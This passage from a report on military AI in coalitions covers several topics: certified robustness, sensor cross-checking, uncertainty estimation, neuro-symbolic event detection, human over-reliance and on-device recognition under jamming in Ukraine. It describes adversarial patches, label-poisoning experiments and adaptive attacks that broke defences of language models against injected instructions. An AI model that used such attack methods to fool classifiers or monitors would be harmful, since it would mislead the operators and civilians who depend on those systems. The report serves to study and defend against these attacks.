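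The protection also applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. A model trained to ignore faint disturbances may still fail against a printed patch. Training on either kind of change would not have prepared it to recognize a Marine hidden in a cardboard box.

### Certified bounds

Some methods can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer has probability p, which must be above one half, no disturbance smaller than

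R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here σ is the strength of the noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and for p = 0.9 it gives 1.28. With σ = 0.5, the guarantee therefore reaches R = 0.64. As with clipping, the size of a disturbance is √(Σδᵢ²).

Smoothing of this kind gives no guarantee against even a tiny patch. If an attacker covers a square of 6 by 6 pixels and changes each of its 108 colour values by half the full range, the size of the disturbance is √(108 × 0.5²) = 5.2, eight times the guaranteed limit. Later methods such as PatchCleanser (2022) cover parts of the picture in turn and can certify an answer against patches up to a set size, but a net over the whole vehicle would be larger than that.

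Smoothing is also slow. If a model takes 50 milliseconds per picture, processing 100 noisy copies takes five seconds, which is too long for a drone that has to react to what is ahead. Formal verification, which proves mathematically how a model will respond to a range of inputs, is difficult to use on large models because it takes so much computing.

### Cross-checking several sensors

Another defence is to compare sensors of different kinds. A plywood van looks right on camera but has no warm engine, and the American microphones would not have recorded it arriving. The benefit depends on how the system combines the sensors' reports.

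Suppose the enemy's tricks fool a camera 60 per cent of the time and a thermal sensor 30 per cent of the time, independently. The table shows how often the enemy succeeds in hiding a vehicle or passing off a dummy as real.

| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Real vehicle stays hidden | Dummy passes as real |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 60% | 60% |
| Either sensor is enough | 18% | 72% |
| Both sensors must agree | 72% | 18% |

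A coalition that fears an ambush would accept a detection from either sensor, which makes real vehicles much harder to hide but fake ones more likely to be believed. One that is short of missiles would require both sensors to agree, which has the opposite effect. Either coalition can also pass disagreements to a person, since a vehicle that appears on only one sensor is suspicious.

A single trick may also work against both sensors. A dummy with a heater inside can look real to both a thermal camera and an ordinary one, and some kinds of smoke block both. If the sensors belong to different allies, jamming the link between them stops the comparison.

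Many newer systems feed all the sensor data into a single model instead of comparing separate answers. Vassilev and colleagues caution that this does not by itself make the system more robust. A model trained only on clean data can fail when an attacker disturbs just one of its sensors, even though the others carry the right information. Researchers have also built attacks that disturb several sensors at once. Adversarial training might help, but the number of combinations to train on can make it impractical.

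### Testing by attackers who know the defence

Many published defences have worked only until someone designed an attack specifically for them, which researchers call an adaptive attack. For example, a defence might blur every picture slightly to remove fine patterns. This will stop patterns designed without the blur in mind, but an attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the calculation and look for a pattern that survives.

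Vassilev and colleagues describe how often defences against altered inputs have been broken. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting such inputs. Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 defences, and argued that designers should build attacks against their own defence instead of testing it only against well-known ones. Some defences had only made it harder to calculate how the loss changes with the input, and attackers defeated them by using an approximation. By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that three approaches had withstood attack: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy or require more computing time, and Vassilev and colleagues still considered building a model that is both accurate and resistant an open problem.

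Designers of defences for language models have made the same mistake of testing against attackers who do not adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against harmful or injected instructions. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. These figures do not carry over to cameras, because text is easier to alter freely than the side of a van.

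A coalition could realistically face an attacker who knows the defence, because the defence is on the same devices as the model and the enemy may capture them. A nation that offers its allies a protected model should therefore let their red teams examine the complete design before running test attacks, although this means revealing more about its technology than it may want to.

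## Knowing when a model can be relied on, from 2018

A model can fail even when no enemy interferes with it. Fresh snow or an unfamiliar type of vehicle may be enough to cause distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the model's training data and those in which it is used. Models often give high confidence scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data, so officers cannot rely on low scores to warn them when this happens.

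### High scores on unfamiliar inputs

Most classifiers turn their raw outputs into scores with a formula called softmax. For each label, it raises e (about 2.72) to the power of the raw output and divides the result by the total for all labels. Raw outputs of 6 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus" become scores of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. The scores always add up to 1, and even a picture of a combine harvester gets one of the three labels. A high score for "tank" therefore means only that the picture looks more like a tank than like a truck or a bus.

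Scores can even rise as an input moves away from the training data. Suppose a model tells tanks from trucks by loudness, and all its training recordings have a loudness between 1 and 5. Its score for "tank" is 1/(1 + e^(−2(x−3))), where x is the loudness, which gives 0.5 at 3 and 0.88 at 4. A helicopter recorded at 10, twice the maximum in training, would score 0.999999 for "tank".

Engineers check whether a model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80 per cent of the answers with a confidence score of 0.8 are right. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that good calibration on ordinary test data did not guarantee good calibration under distribution shift. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks performed best under shift, but a small device would have to run all of them.

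A middling score is also ambiguous because it can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the observation itself. For example, a tank and a truck may look identical through thick haze, and more training won't separate them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model having seen too little relevant evidence, and more data can reduce it. A coalition would move a sensor closer to deal with the haze, but would ask whether an ally has a better model if its own lacked evidence.

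### Accuracy in the field

The best-known public accuracy figures are for Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In early 2024, Bloomberg reported that members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* repeats these figures and points to training data weighted towards deserts. *Project Maven How US AI System Failed to Change Ukrainian Conflict* (2024), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, quotes Bloomberg as reporting that Maven's figure could drop to 30 per cent on a snowy day. Without a figure for how well people identify tanks in snow, it is hard to tell how much of the drop was specific to Maven.

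Earlier figures for Project Maven's accuracy seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a press report that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into its first combat trials. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

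Software can find most of its targets even when more than half of its alerts are false. Suppose a drone films 100 people and 900 bushes, rocks and shadows. The software finds 80 of the people but also mistakes 90 of the other objects for people, so 90 of its 170 alerts, or 53 per cent, are false. That share rises as targets become rarer, which is why a single accuracy figure is little help to an officer deciding whether to believe an alert.

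In Ukraine, the Americans dealt with distribution shift by retraining. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that in early 2022 the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite pictures and had technology companies improve the algorithms overnight. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, the models also performed poorly on tanks whose turrets had been blown off, and training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. The Pentagon narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine. This shows that an army can repair a model during a war if it has fresh pictures, people to label them and large computers, all of which are scarce at the tactical edge.

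The figures from 2024 are out of date, and newer public accounts are vaguer. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* but gives no number. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) reports that American intelligence and defence organisations still rely mostly on people to analyse images. It attributes this to the institutions and considers the technology ready, so the reliance on people is weak evidence that current models are poor.

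NGA has begun to accredit models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* describes the agency's criteria for accuracy, reliability and security, and ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports a 90-day process in which companies can submit models for approval. Accreditation would be most useful to an ally if it came with separate results for snow, smoke and darkness. If a model gets 60 of 100 snowy pictures right, its true accuracy in snow is probably between about 50 and 70 per cent. The same score on 20 pictures would widen that range to about 40 to 80 per cent.

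How accurate a model has to be also depends on how much harm its mistakes would do, so the same model could be good enough for one operation and unacceptable for another. If a false alarm does nine times as much harm as a missed target, it makes sense to act only when the probability of a real target is above 0.9. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold drops to 0.5. Manson describes a similar argument inside the US military, where some would accept more errors in a sea battle than in a city because fewer civilians would be nearby.

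### Evidential deep learning

DAIS ITA looked for a way to make a network report when it had little basis for an answer. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced softmax with outputs that cannot fall below zero, and treated each output as the amount of evidence for a label. With K labels and evidence e₁ to e_K, the total strength is

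S = (e₁ + 1) + (e₂ + 1) + … + (e_K + 1)

The belief in label k is e_k/S, and the uncertainty is K/S. The beliefs and the uncertainty always add up to 1.

| Evidence for tank, truck, bus | Strength | Beliefs | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 2, 1 | 18 | 0.67, 0.11, 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The network can still give an ordinary probability for each label, (e_k + 1)/S, which is 0.72 for "tank" in the first row and 0.5 in the second. The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of probabilities is. More evidence makes the distribution narrower.

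Nobody labels pictures with amounts of evidence, so the network has to learn them from ordinary labels. For each training example, the loss is

sum over k of [ (y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1) ]

Here p_k is the probability of label k, and y_k is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. The first term measures error, and the second measures how spread out the distribution is.

| Evidence | Loss if it is a tank | Loss if it is a truck |
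|---|---|---|
| 12, 2, 1 | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Strong evidence lowers the loss if it supports the right label and raises it otherwise. Sensoy and colleagues also penalise any evidence that favours a wrong label. The penalty's weight, λ, grows over the first ten passes through the data, so that the network can keep learning hard examples before the penalty reaches full strength.

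In one demonstration, researchers gradually rotated a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130, assigning a high probability to each answer. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees. The researchers also trained networks on digits and tested them on letters, and trained networks on five classes of small photographs and tested them on five other classes. The evidential network showed more uncertainty about the unfamiliar classes than the rival methods did. Its accuracy on digits was 99.3 per cent, compared with 99.4 for an ordinary network.

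The method needs only one network and one pass per input, which suits small devices. But the tests used small images from standard datasets, and the difference between digits and letters is much greater than the difference between a familiar tank and the same tank under snow.

### Discounting an ally's report

Sensoy and colleagues took their beliefs and uncertainties from subjective logic, a system for calculating with uncertain opinions that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed. It includes a rule for second-hand opinions. If the receiver trusts a source at level t, between 0 and 1, each belief is multiplied by t, and whatever is lost becomes uncertainty:

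new uncertainty = 1 − t × (sum of the beliefs)

Suppose the evidence of 12, 2 and 1 comes from a Kish camera that the British trust at 0.8. The beliefs fall to 0.53, 0.09 and 0.04, and the uncertainty doubles from 0.17 to 0.33. At full trust, 6 units of evidence would give the same uncertainty, so a trust level that seems high has the same effect on uncertainty as losing 9 of the original 15 units. The uncertainty cannot fall below 0.2, however much evidence this camera provides.

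If an American camera independently sends the same report and the British trust it equally, they can add the two discounted amounts of evidence, which gives 12 units and an uncertainty of 0.2. But if both cameras run the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding their evidence counts the same evidence twice.

Someone also has to choose t. The obvious basis is the model's past accuracy, but that record has to come from similar conditions. A t of 0.8 may be right for a model in a desert and much too high for the same model in snow. An alliance may also find it awkward to assign a low value to one of its members.

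### When the uncertainty itself misleads

Later researchers doubted that the quantity called "evidence" actually measures evidence. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argued in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that this kind of training does not properly reward a network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

The haze example shows the problem. Suppose tanks and trucks look identical and half the training pictures carry each label. The network should learn that the odds are even. After millions of pictures, it should also have almost no epistemic uncertainty, because further pictures would teach it nothing. If it gives both labels the same evidence e, the average loss with the penalty is

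0.5 + 0.5/(2e + 3) + λ × [ln(1 + e) − e/(1 + e)]

The uncertainty depends on λ, a training setting, and not on how many pictures the network saw. With λ = 1, the final weight that Sensoy and colleagues used, the loss is lowest at e = 0.12, which gives an uncertainty of 0.89. With λ = 0.1, it is lowest at e = 1.8, which gives an uncertainty of 0.36.

In a coalition, two allies who trained models on identical data with these two settings would report amounts of evidence that differ by a factor of 15. A system that added their reports would give one ally far more influence than the other for no good reason.

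In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) confirmed that the uncertainty reported by evidential deep learning does not vanish even with infinite data. They concluded that the method is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at measuring uncertainty. They suggested accounting for uncertainty about the model itself, which improves the results but takes more computing.

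Defenders of the method have mostly responded by changing it. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) proposes dropping both the penalty and the term for spread, and making the constant K in the uncertainty formula adjustable. This may improve results on standard tests, but an adjustable constant makes two allies' numbers even less likely to mean the same thing. A coalition can reasonably send pictures with high uncertainty to a person for checking, but it should test every partner's model on a common set of pictures before combining the models' numbers.

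### The Anglova case study

DAIS ITA combined its methods in a fictional scenario of an attack on a city. *Coalition Situational Understanding Via Adaptive, Trusted and Resilient Distributed Artificial Intelligence Analytics* (Preece, Braines and colleagues, 2021) bases the attack on Anglova, the NATO scenario behind the public radio data set described earlier. A coordinated attack is a good test because such attacks are rare, so there are few examples to learn from.

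1. Different partners own the services that process camera pictures, social media posts and sounds. Each service turns its raw material into simple events, such as a gunshot at a certain place and time.
2. Each event carries its uncertainty with it.
3. An analyst adds a rule that describes which events, close together in time and place, would form a coordinated attack.
4. Reasoning software applies the rule to the partners' reports and produces a combined judgement, which it can explain by listing the events and the rule behind it.

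The analyst faces the same trade-off in choosing a rule as in cross-checking sensors. An analyst who requires all three kinds of report might miss an attack that nobody posts about, but accepting any two would raise more false alarms. Social media reports are also hard to count as separate evidence, because a hundred people may be repeating one rumour.

The programme had a tool for entering such knowledge, Cogni-Sketch, built around a knowledge graph, which is a network of named things and the links between them. Barrett-Powell and colleagues considered it well suited to high-level reasoning but poorly suited to a continuous stream of events, so they built their map display separately and connected the two.

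Preece and colleagues argue that using explainable services and several kinds of sensor makes the whole system much harder to attack. Their case study shows how the parts fit together, but one constructed attack cannot show how often the combined judgement would be right or how many false alarms the system would raise in an ordinary month.

### Joining networks to rules

Such a system could reason using networks trained in advance, but someone would have to label thousands of individual sounds. DeepProbCEP, also from the programme, avoids this by training the network through the rules. The network assigns each second of sound a probability for each of ten classes, such as siren or gunshot. A logic layer then uses those probabilities to calculate the probability that a complex event has occurred.

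Suppose the rule for a "siren alert" is two sirens in succession, and the network gives the two seconds siren probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The probability of the alert is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the training example is labelled as an alert, 0.3 is too low. The logic consists only of additions and multiplications, so the program can calculate how changing each input would affect the result. Raising the first probability by 0.1 raises the result by 0.05, and raising the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.06. Training therefore increases both, and over many examples the network learns to recognise a siren although nobody has labelled one.

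Roig Vilamala, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing*, tested a hybrid neuro-symbolic system on city sounds, with 750 training examples in each of ten passes. When the two matching sounds were at most two seconds apart, the hybrid recognised 52 per cent of the patterns, compared with 18 per cent for a plain neural network. The hybrid also identified 64 per cent of individual sounds, compared with 7 per cent for the plain network. The results are modest, and the comparison network was simple.

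The gains were larger with cleaner inputs. *DeepProbCEP* (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2023) used handwritten digits to represent the simple events. Trained on 100 examples, the hybrid could be more accurate than two stronger types of neural network trained on 400,000. With 5,000 examples, its accuracy was between 96 and 99 per cent, depending on the length of the time window. However, the neural networks had to learn the rule from examples, while the hybrid was given the correct one. In the field, an analyst who writes the wrong rule would lose much of this advantage.

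Users can also change the rules without retraining. Roig Vilamala and colleagues trained a model that reached 97.5 per cent. After they replaced all its rules, doubled the time window and added conditions about events that must not occur, it still reached 96.3 per cent. An analyst could therefore respond to a new enemy tactic within minutes, as long as the tactic involves events the network already recognises.

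DeepProbCEP's main drawback is its speed. It processed 34 training examples a second with the shortest window and 4 with the longest, while Neuroplex, a rival hybrid that imitates the rules with a second neural network, was 15 to 25 times faster. *An Empirical Evaluation of Neural and Neuro-symbolic Approaches* (2024) also notes that both systems had dealt only with simple patterns and timelines; a real attack may unfold over hours.

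When nobody knows the rule, a program can try to learn it from examples. DAIS ITA used FastLAS, which searches for logical rules that fit the examples and ranks them by a criterion the user chooses. Suppose the town has records of five attacks and five harmless evenings. "A bang" fits all the attacks but also four of the harmless evenings. "A bang, then people running within a minute" fits only the attacks. If all five attacks happened on Tuesdays, the same rule with "on a Tuesday" added would fit equally well, but a preference for short rules would exclude the longer version. An analyst can read the learned rule and reject it if it fits by accident, which is much harder to do with a model made of a million weights.

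### Resistance to false labels

The programme also wanted these hybrids to withstand poisoning. *Robust Complex Event Processing with Sparse Data Using a Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach* warns that another coalition member may have manipulated the training data. The tests covered false labels for complex events but not the hostile model updates discussed earlier.

Random false labels did little harm until there were many of them. *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2021) reported almost no loss of accuracy on city sounds with 20 per cent of labels randomised, but training became unreliable at 40 per cent. The 2023 tests on the digits showed a serious effect only when nearly all the labels were random. The rules help because random errors push the network in many directions, while the correct labels all push it the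 same way.

An attacker would choose more carefully which labels to falsify. In another of the 2023 tests, the researchers relabelled one type of complex event as another. As the share of false labels grew, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the model's success at recognising the targeted event fell almost to zero. Complete failure on one of eleven equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only about nine percentage points, and by much less if the class is rare. Roig Vilamala and colleagues concluded that users have to check each class separately. To do this, a coalition would need trustworthy examples of the event that an enemy wants to hide.

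### Explanations and their limits

Officers cannot retest a model before every decision, but an explanation may help them judge an individual answer. Barrett-Powell and colleagues wanted layered explanations, with one layer to help an engineer check that the system had reached its answer properly and another to help a user judge whether the answer was right.

Their display highlights the parts of a video or sound recording that contributed most to a detection. In one clip of a shooting, it marked the gunman in red but not a passer-by, and showed that the picture had mattered more than the sound. If it highlighted the snow around a tank, a user would have reason to doubt the tank detector.

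Such highlights can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of networks with random ones. Some explanation methods still produced very similar highlights, so the highlights could not have depended much on what the networks had learned. They may have just traced the edges of objects, which looks convincing to a person.

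DAIS ITA researchers then examined the measures used to decide which explanation method is best. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) found that these measures could be unreliable and inconsistent, and that small differences in how they were calculated affected the results. A claim that one method is more faithful to the model than another may therefore depend on the measure. The poisoning experiments also showed that explanations from corrupted and uncorrupted models can look almost the same.

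Explanations from logical rules are easier to check because the user can follow each step. But the rules are applied to the neural network's labels, which can be wrong. If the network labels the sound of a slammed door as an explosion, the system can apply its rules correctly and still infer an attack.

### How people use a model's advice

A good warning is useful only if people respond to it sensibly, and experiments have found that people rely on algorithms both too little and too much. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and gave some of the participants advice. People with the least experience of AI were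 slightly averse to it, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. The participants were members of the public, so trained soldiers might behave differently.

Explanations do not necessarily help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice whether or not it was correct. Suppose, for example, that a model is right 80 per cent of the time. A person accepts 90 per cent of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones, and after rejecting an answer finds the right one 70 per cent of the time. Together, the person and the model are right about 85 per cent of the time. If explanations raise acceptance to 98 per cent of correct answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones, their joint accuracy falls to about 82 per cent.

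Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. In the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, the people were better, at 84 per cent against the AI's 60. As models improve, having a person check every answer may begin to lower accuracy, even if there are still legal and moral reasons to require it.

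One remedy for over-reliance is to make people form their own view before they see the model's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that designs of this kind reduced over-reliance, but people liked the most effective ones least. These designs also take time, and the military wants AI to save time.

Accounts from 2026 suggest that people may have little time left to check a model's output. According to GZERO Media (2026), large language models helped raise the number of targets Maven could process from 1,000 a day to 5,000. One person checking all of them around the clock would have 17 seconds for each instead of 86. Manson told the outlet that the ability to cross-check was eroding, although commanders still make the final decision. Kraus quotes an officer from her book who described approving the software's conclusions in quick succession.

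CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues instead that the system can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, because people validate the AI's labels. The officer's story does not refute this, since the detections may have been correct and easy to confirm. The military could test the claim by mixing known false detections into the officers' normal work and counting how many they accept.

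## Jammed links and models that run on the device, from 2022

The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements dating from the early 2010s, when American forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan against opponents who did little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian jamming shortened the drone's range, broke its connections and damaged its reputation with Ukrainian troops, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a drone that could cope with the jamming.

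Kott had predicted that an enemy would attack the links. Recognition, in which a model identifies what a sensor has recorded, would then have to move from distant servers to the drone, vehicle or sensor itself. Much of it has moved in Ukraine, but the country's best-documented system still analyses video on servers.

### What jamming does to a link

A jammer transmits radio noise on the frequencies a link uses, so the receiver cannot pick out the signal. Suppose a camera sends video to a relay 10 kilometres away, and an enemy jammer of the same power stands 1 kilometre from the relay. Over open ground, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so the noise arrives 100 times as strong as the video signal.

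The most that a link can carry is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the data rate, B is the width of the channel in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. On a channel of 1 MHz, a signal ten times as strong as the noise can carry up to 3.5 Mbit/s, which is enough for video. With the jammer on, the limit drops to about 14 kbit/s. A minute of video at 2 Mbit/s would then take more than two hours to send, but a 100-byte alert would still take less than a tenth of a second. Real radios fall short of this limit, and many lose the connection completely. Still, a device that can recognise a vehicle by itself needs only a brief gap in the jamming to report it.

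CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Links therefore tend to fail close to the equipment a commander most wants to see. Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones, and hills and buildings block signals too.

Jamming also drowns out satellite navigation signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A drone may then recognise a tank without knowing where the tank is. Skydio's newer drone works out its position from six wide-angle cameras. At first this worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras could not pick out enough ground detail from higher up. The company says it has since raised the limit to 300 metres.

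### Recognition at the sensor and on the server

Ukraine's Zvook network recognises aircraft by their sound, at the sensor itself. Each station costs about $500 and has a microphone, a curved dish that concentrates sound, and a computer the size of a shoebox. The computer first filters out cars, birds and voices, then classifies possible aircraft as helicopters, cruise missiles or types of drone. An alert usually appears on the military's shared map within 12 seconds. To keep Russia from locating them, crews can leave their radars off until Zvook alerts them.

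CSIS gives Zvook's false positive rate as 1.6 per cent. If a station judged a new clip every ten seconds and misjudged 1.6 per cent of the harmless ones, it would raise about 138 false alarms a day. The figure is therefore more likely to be the share of alerts that are false.

Video takes far more computing, and Ukraine does much of the analysis centrally. Volunteers started the work in 2022 and later became the defence ministry's Avengers team. They first labelled footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, traffic on those roads stopped and the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone video, in which the angle, resolution and size of objects vary much more.

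The team then wrote common rules for labelling and set aside test footage, including tanks in other colours, under nets and in bushes. The team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one. The small models run within VEZHA, the video-streaming part of the military's DELTA information system. Because the analysis needs so much computing, the team reserves the most thorough processing for high-altitude or blurred footage and leaves clear pictures from low-flying drones to people.

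The published performance figures come from the ministry:

- Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, gave an early figure of 12,000 vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week, from drones and fixed cameras.
- Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (2025) counted the streams from fixed-wing drones along the front.
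- UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do* repeats the ministry's 2025 claims that Avengers could identify about 70 per cent of enemy equipment in video and detect an object in 2.2 seconds.
- Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from August 2026, puts the volume at over 100,000 streams a month and the share of targets detected in real time at 70 per cent.

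The volume has doubled, but the 70 per cent figure is unchanged. The ministry may be repeating an old result, or the system may have remained as accurate on harder targets, since the training data now include infantry and aircraft. The figure also leaves out false alarms. Unless the ministry tested the system on footage where it already knew every target, it could not count those that both the software and the analysts missed, so the true share is probably lower than 70 per cent.

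A delay of 2.2 seconds is short for a map. It would be far too long for a device that has to follow a truck, because a truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres in that time.

These figures partly contradict Kott, who did not think it viable to send such work to a distant data centre. Enough video gets through to make central analysis worthwhile, perhaps because fixed-wing drones fly high enough to keep a clear path to a receiver. An earlier ministry statement, reported by ITC.ua, described a plan that included both AI on the drones and more cloud computing. A server can run larger models and combine many video streams, but a model on the drone can keep working when the link fails.

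### Stores of combat footage

The Avengers training set contains 5 million labelled frames, according to the ministry. At 30 frames a second, that many frames would make only 46 hours of continuous video. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the same number of frames taken from many different flights would be much more useful for training. If a person needs 30 seconds to label a frame, labelling the whole set would take over 40,000 hours.

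Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, has a much larger store of video. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* that the company will use 500,000 hours of it to train models. That is about 54 billion frames, far too many to label by hand. The company has not disclosed exactly who supplies the footage, according to RBC-Ukraine, but says approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can already use it.

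These stores provide usefully labelled battlefield data, which Kott complained in 2018 was scarce. But the data come from one war, with its own landscape, cameras and vehicles, so a model trained on them may do badly in a desert or at sea. An ally should test it in those settings before using it there.

### What people and models do in 2026

In March 2025, CSIS wrote that Ukraine had no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield, only separate functions such as recognition and tracking. By July 2026, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) was describing widespread use of drones with AI.

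People still make most of the decisions on the Ukrainian side. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) reported that pilots flew the drones manually, while neural networks recognised objects and took over for the last stretch of the flight. Valle thought full autonomy might be technically possible but hardly desirable for the military. For reconnaissance video, CSIS found that people did most of the classifying and logging, while software helped them decide which streams to watch first.

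The division of work is changing, though. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*, the ministry says models trained on its data can also let a drone search a defined area and detect targets by itself. Unmanned Airspace reports that the ministry wants every drone at the front to use computer vision. In October, Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

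Ground vehicles are further behind. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes a mission in late August in which Ukrainian supply robots followed a route for 17 hours using software from their maker, TENCORE. The software looks for tracks left by other vehicles and assesses whether an obstacle blocks the way based on its size and nature, without having to identify it. TENCORE calls the mission the first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles. But most of the units that contacted the company need vehicles that can keep moving without an operator, a radio link or GPS, which TENCORE is still developing.

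On the Russian side, the best public account is Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, another CSIS study, which draws on official documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. It describes very different levels of recognition:

| Russian system | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance drones from the company ZALA | Marks objects of interest in the video during flight | Select targets at a ground station |
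| Molniya, a cheap mass-produced drone | Follows a moving shape without identifying it | Choose the object to follow |
| V2U | Searches for and selects targets with no link to an operator | Prepare and launch it |

The evidence on the V2U comes from wreckage. Drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, but those recovered in October and November had no communication equipment. This is strong evidence that nobody controlled the later drones in flight, but it reveals little about how well they recognise objects. Bondar notes that Russia has continued to use V2Us despite civilian casualties.

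LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Molniya killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, and that an analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its target itself. If so, some Molniyas now do more than Bondar described in April.

Claims that Russian drones cooperate need more caution. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says the V2U coordinates dozens of drones. Bondar describes groups of six or seven. These drones may recognise one another by painted markings, though Bondar calls this an inference.

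Removing a drone's radio solves the problem of jamming, but the drone then cannot send back what it has seen, so it adds nothing to the shared picture unless it returns. It also cannot receive word that a ceasefire has begun or that the trucks ahead are carrying refugees. It may label a truck correctly, but the label does not show whose truck it is or why it is there, so by the doctrine's definitions the drone has a little situational awareness and no understanding.

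### The limits of a small device

The software company Ultralytics publishes a family of object detectors called YOLOv5 in several sizes. Its own figures show how much less accurate the smaller models are. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the everyday objects in photographs and outlines them more precisely. The times are for processing one picture, 640 pixels across, on an ordinary processor.

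| Version | Weights | Memory at 32 bits | Memory at 8 bits | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 1.9 million | 7.6 MB | 1.9 MB | 45 ms | 28.0 |
| Small | 7.2 million | 29 MB | 7.2 MB | 98 ms | 37.4 |
| Medium | 21.2 million | 85 MB | 21 MB | 224 ms | 45.4 |
| Extra large | 86.7 million | 347 MB | 87 MB | 766 ms | 50.7 |

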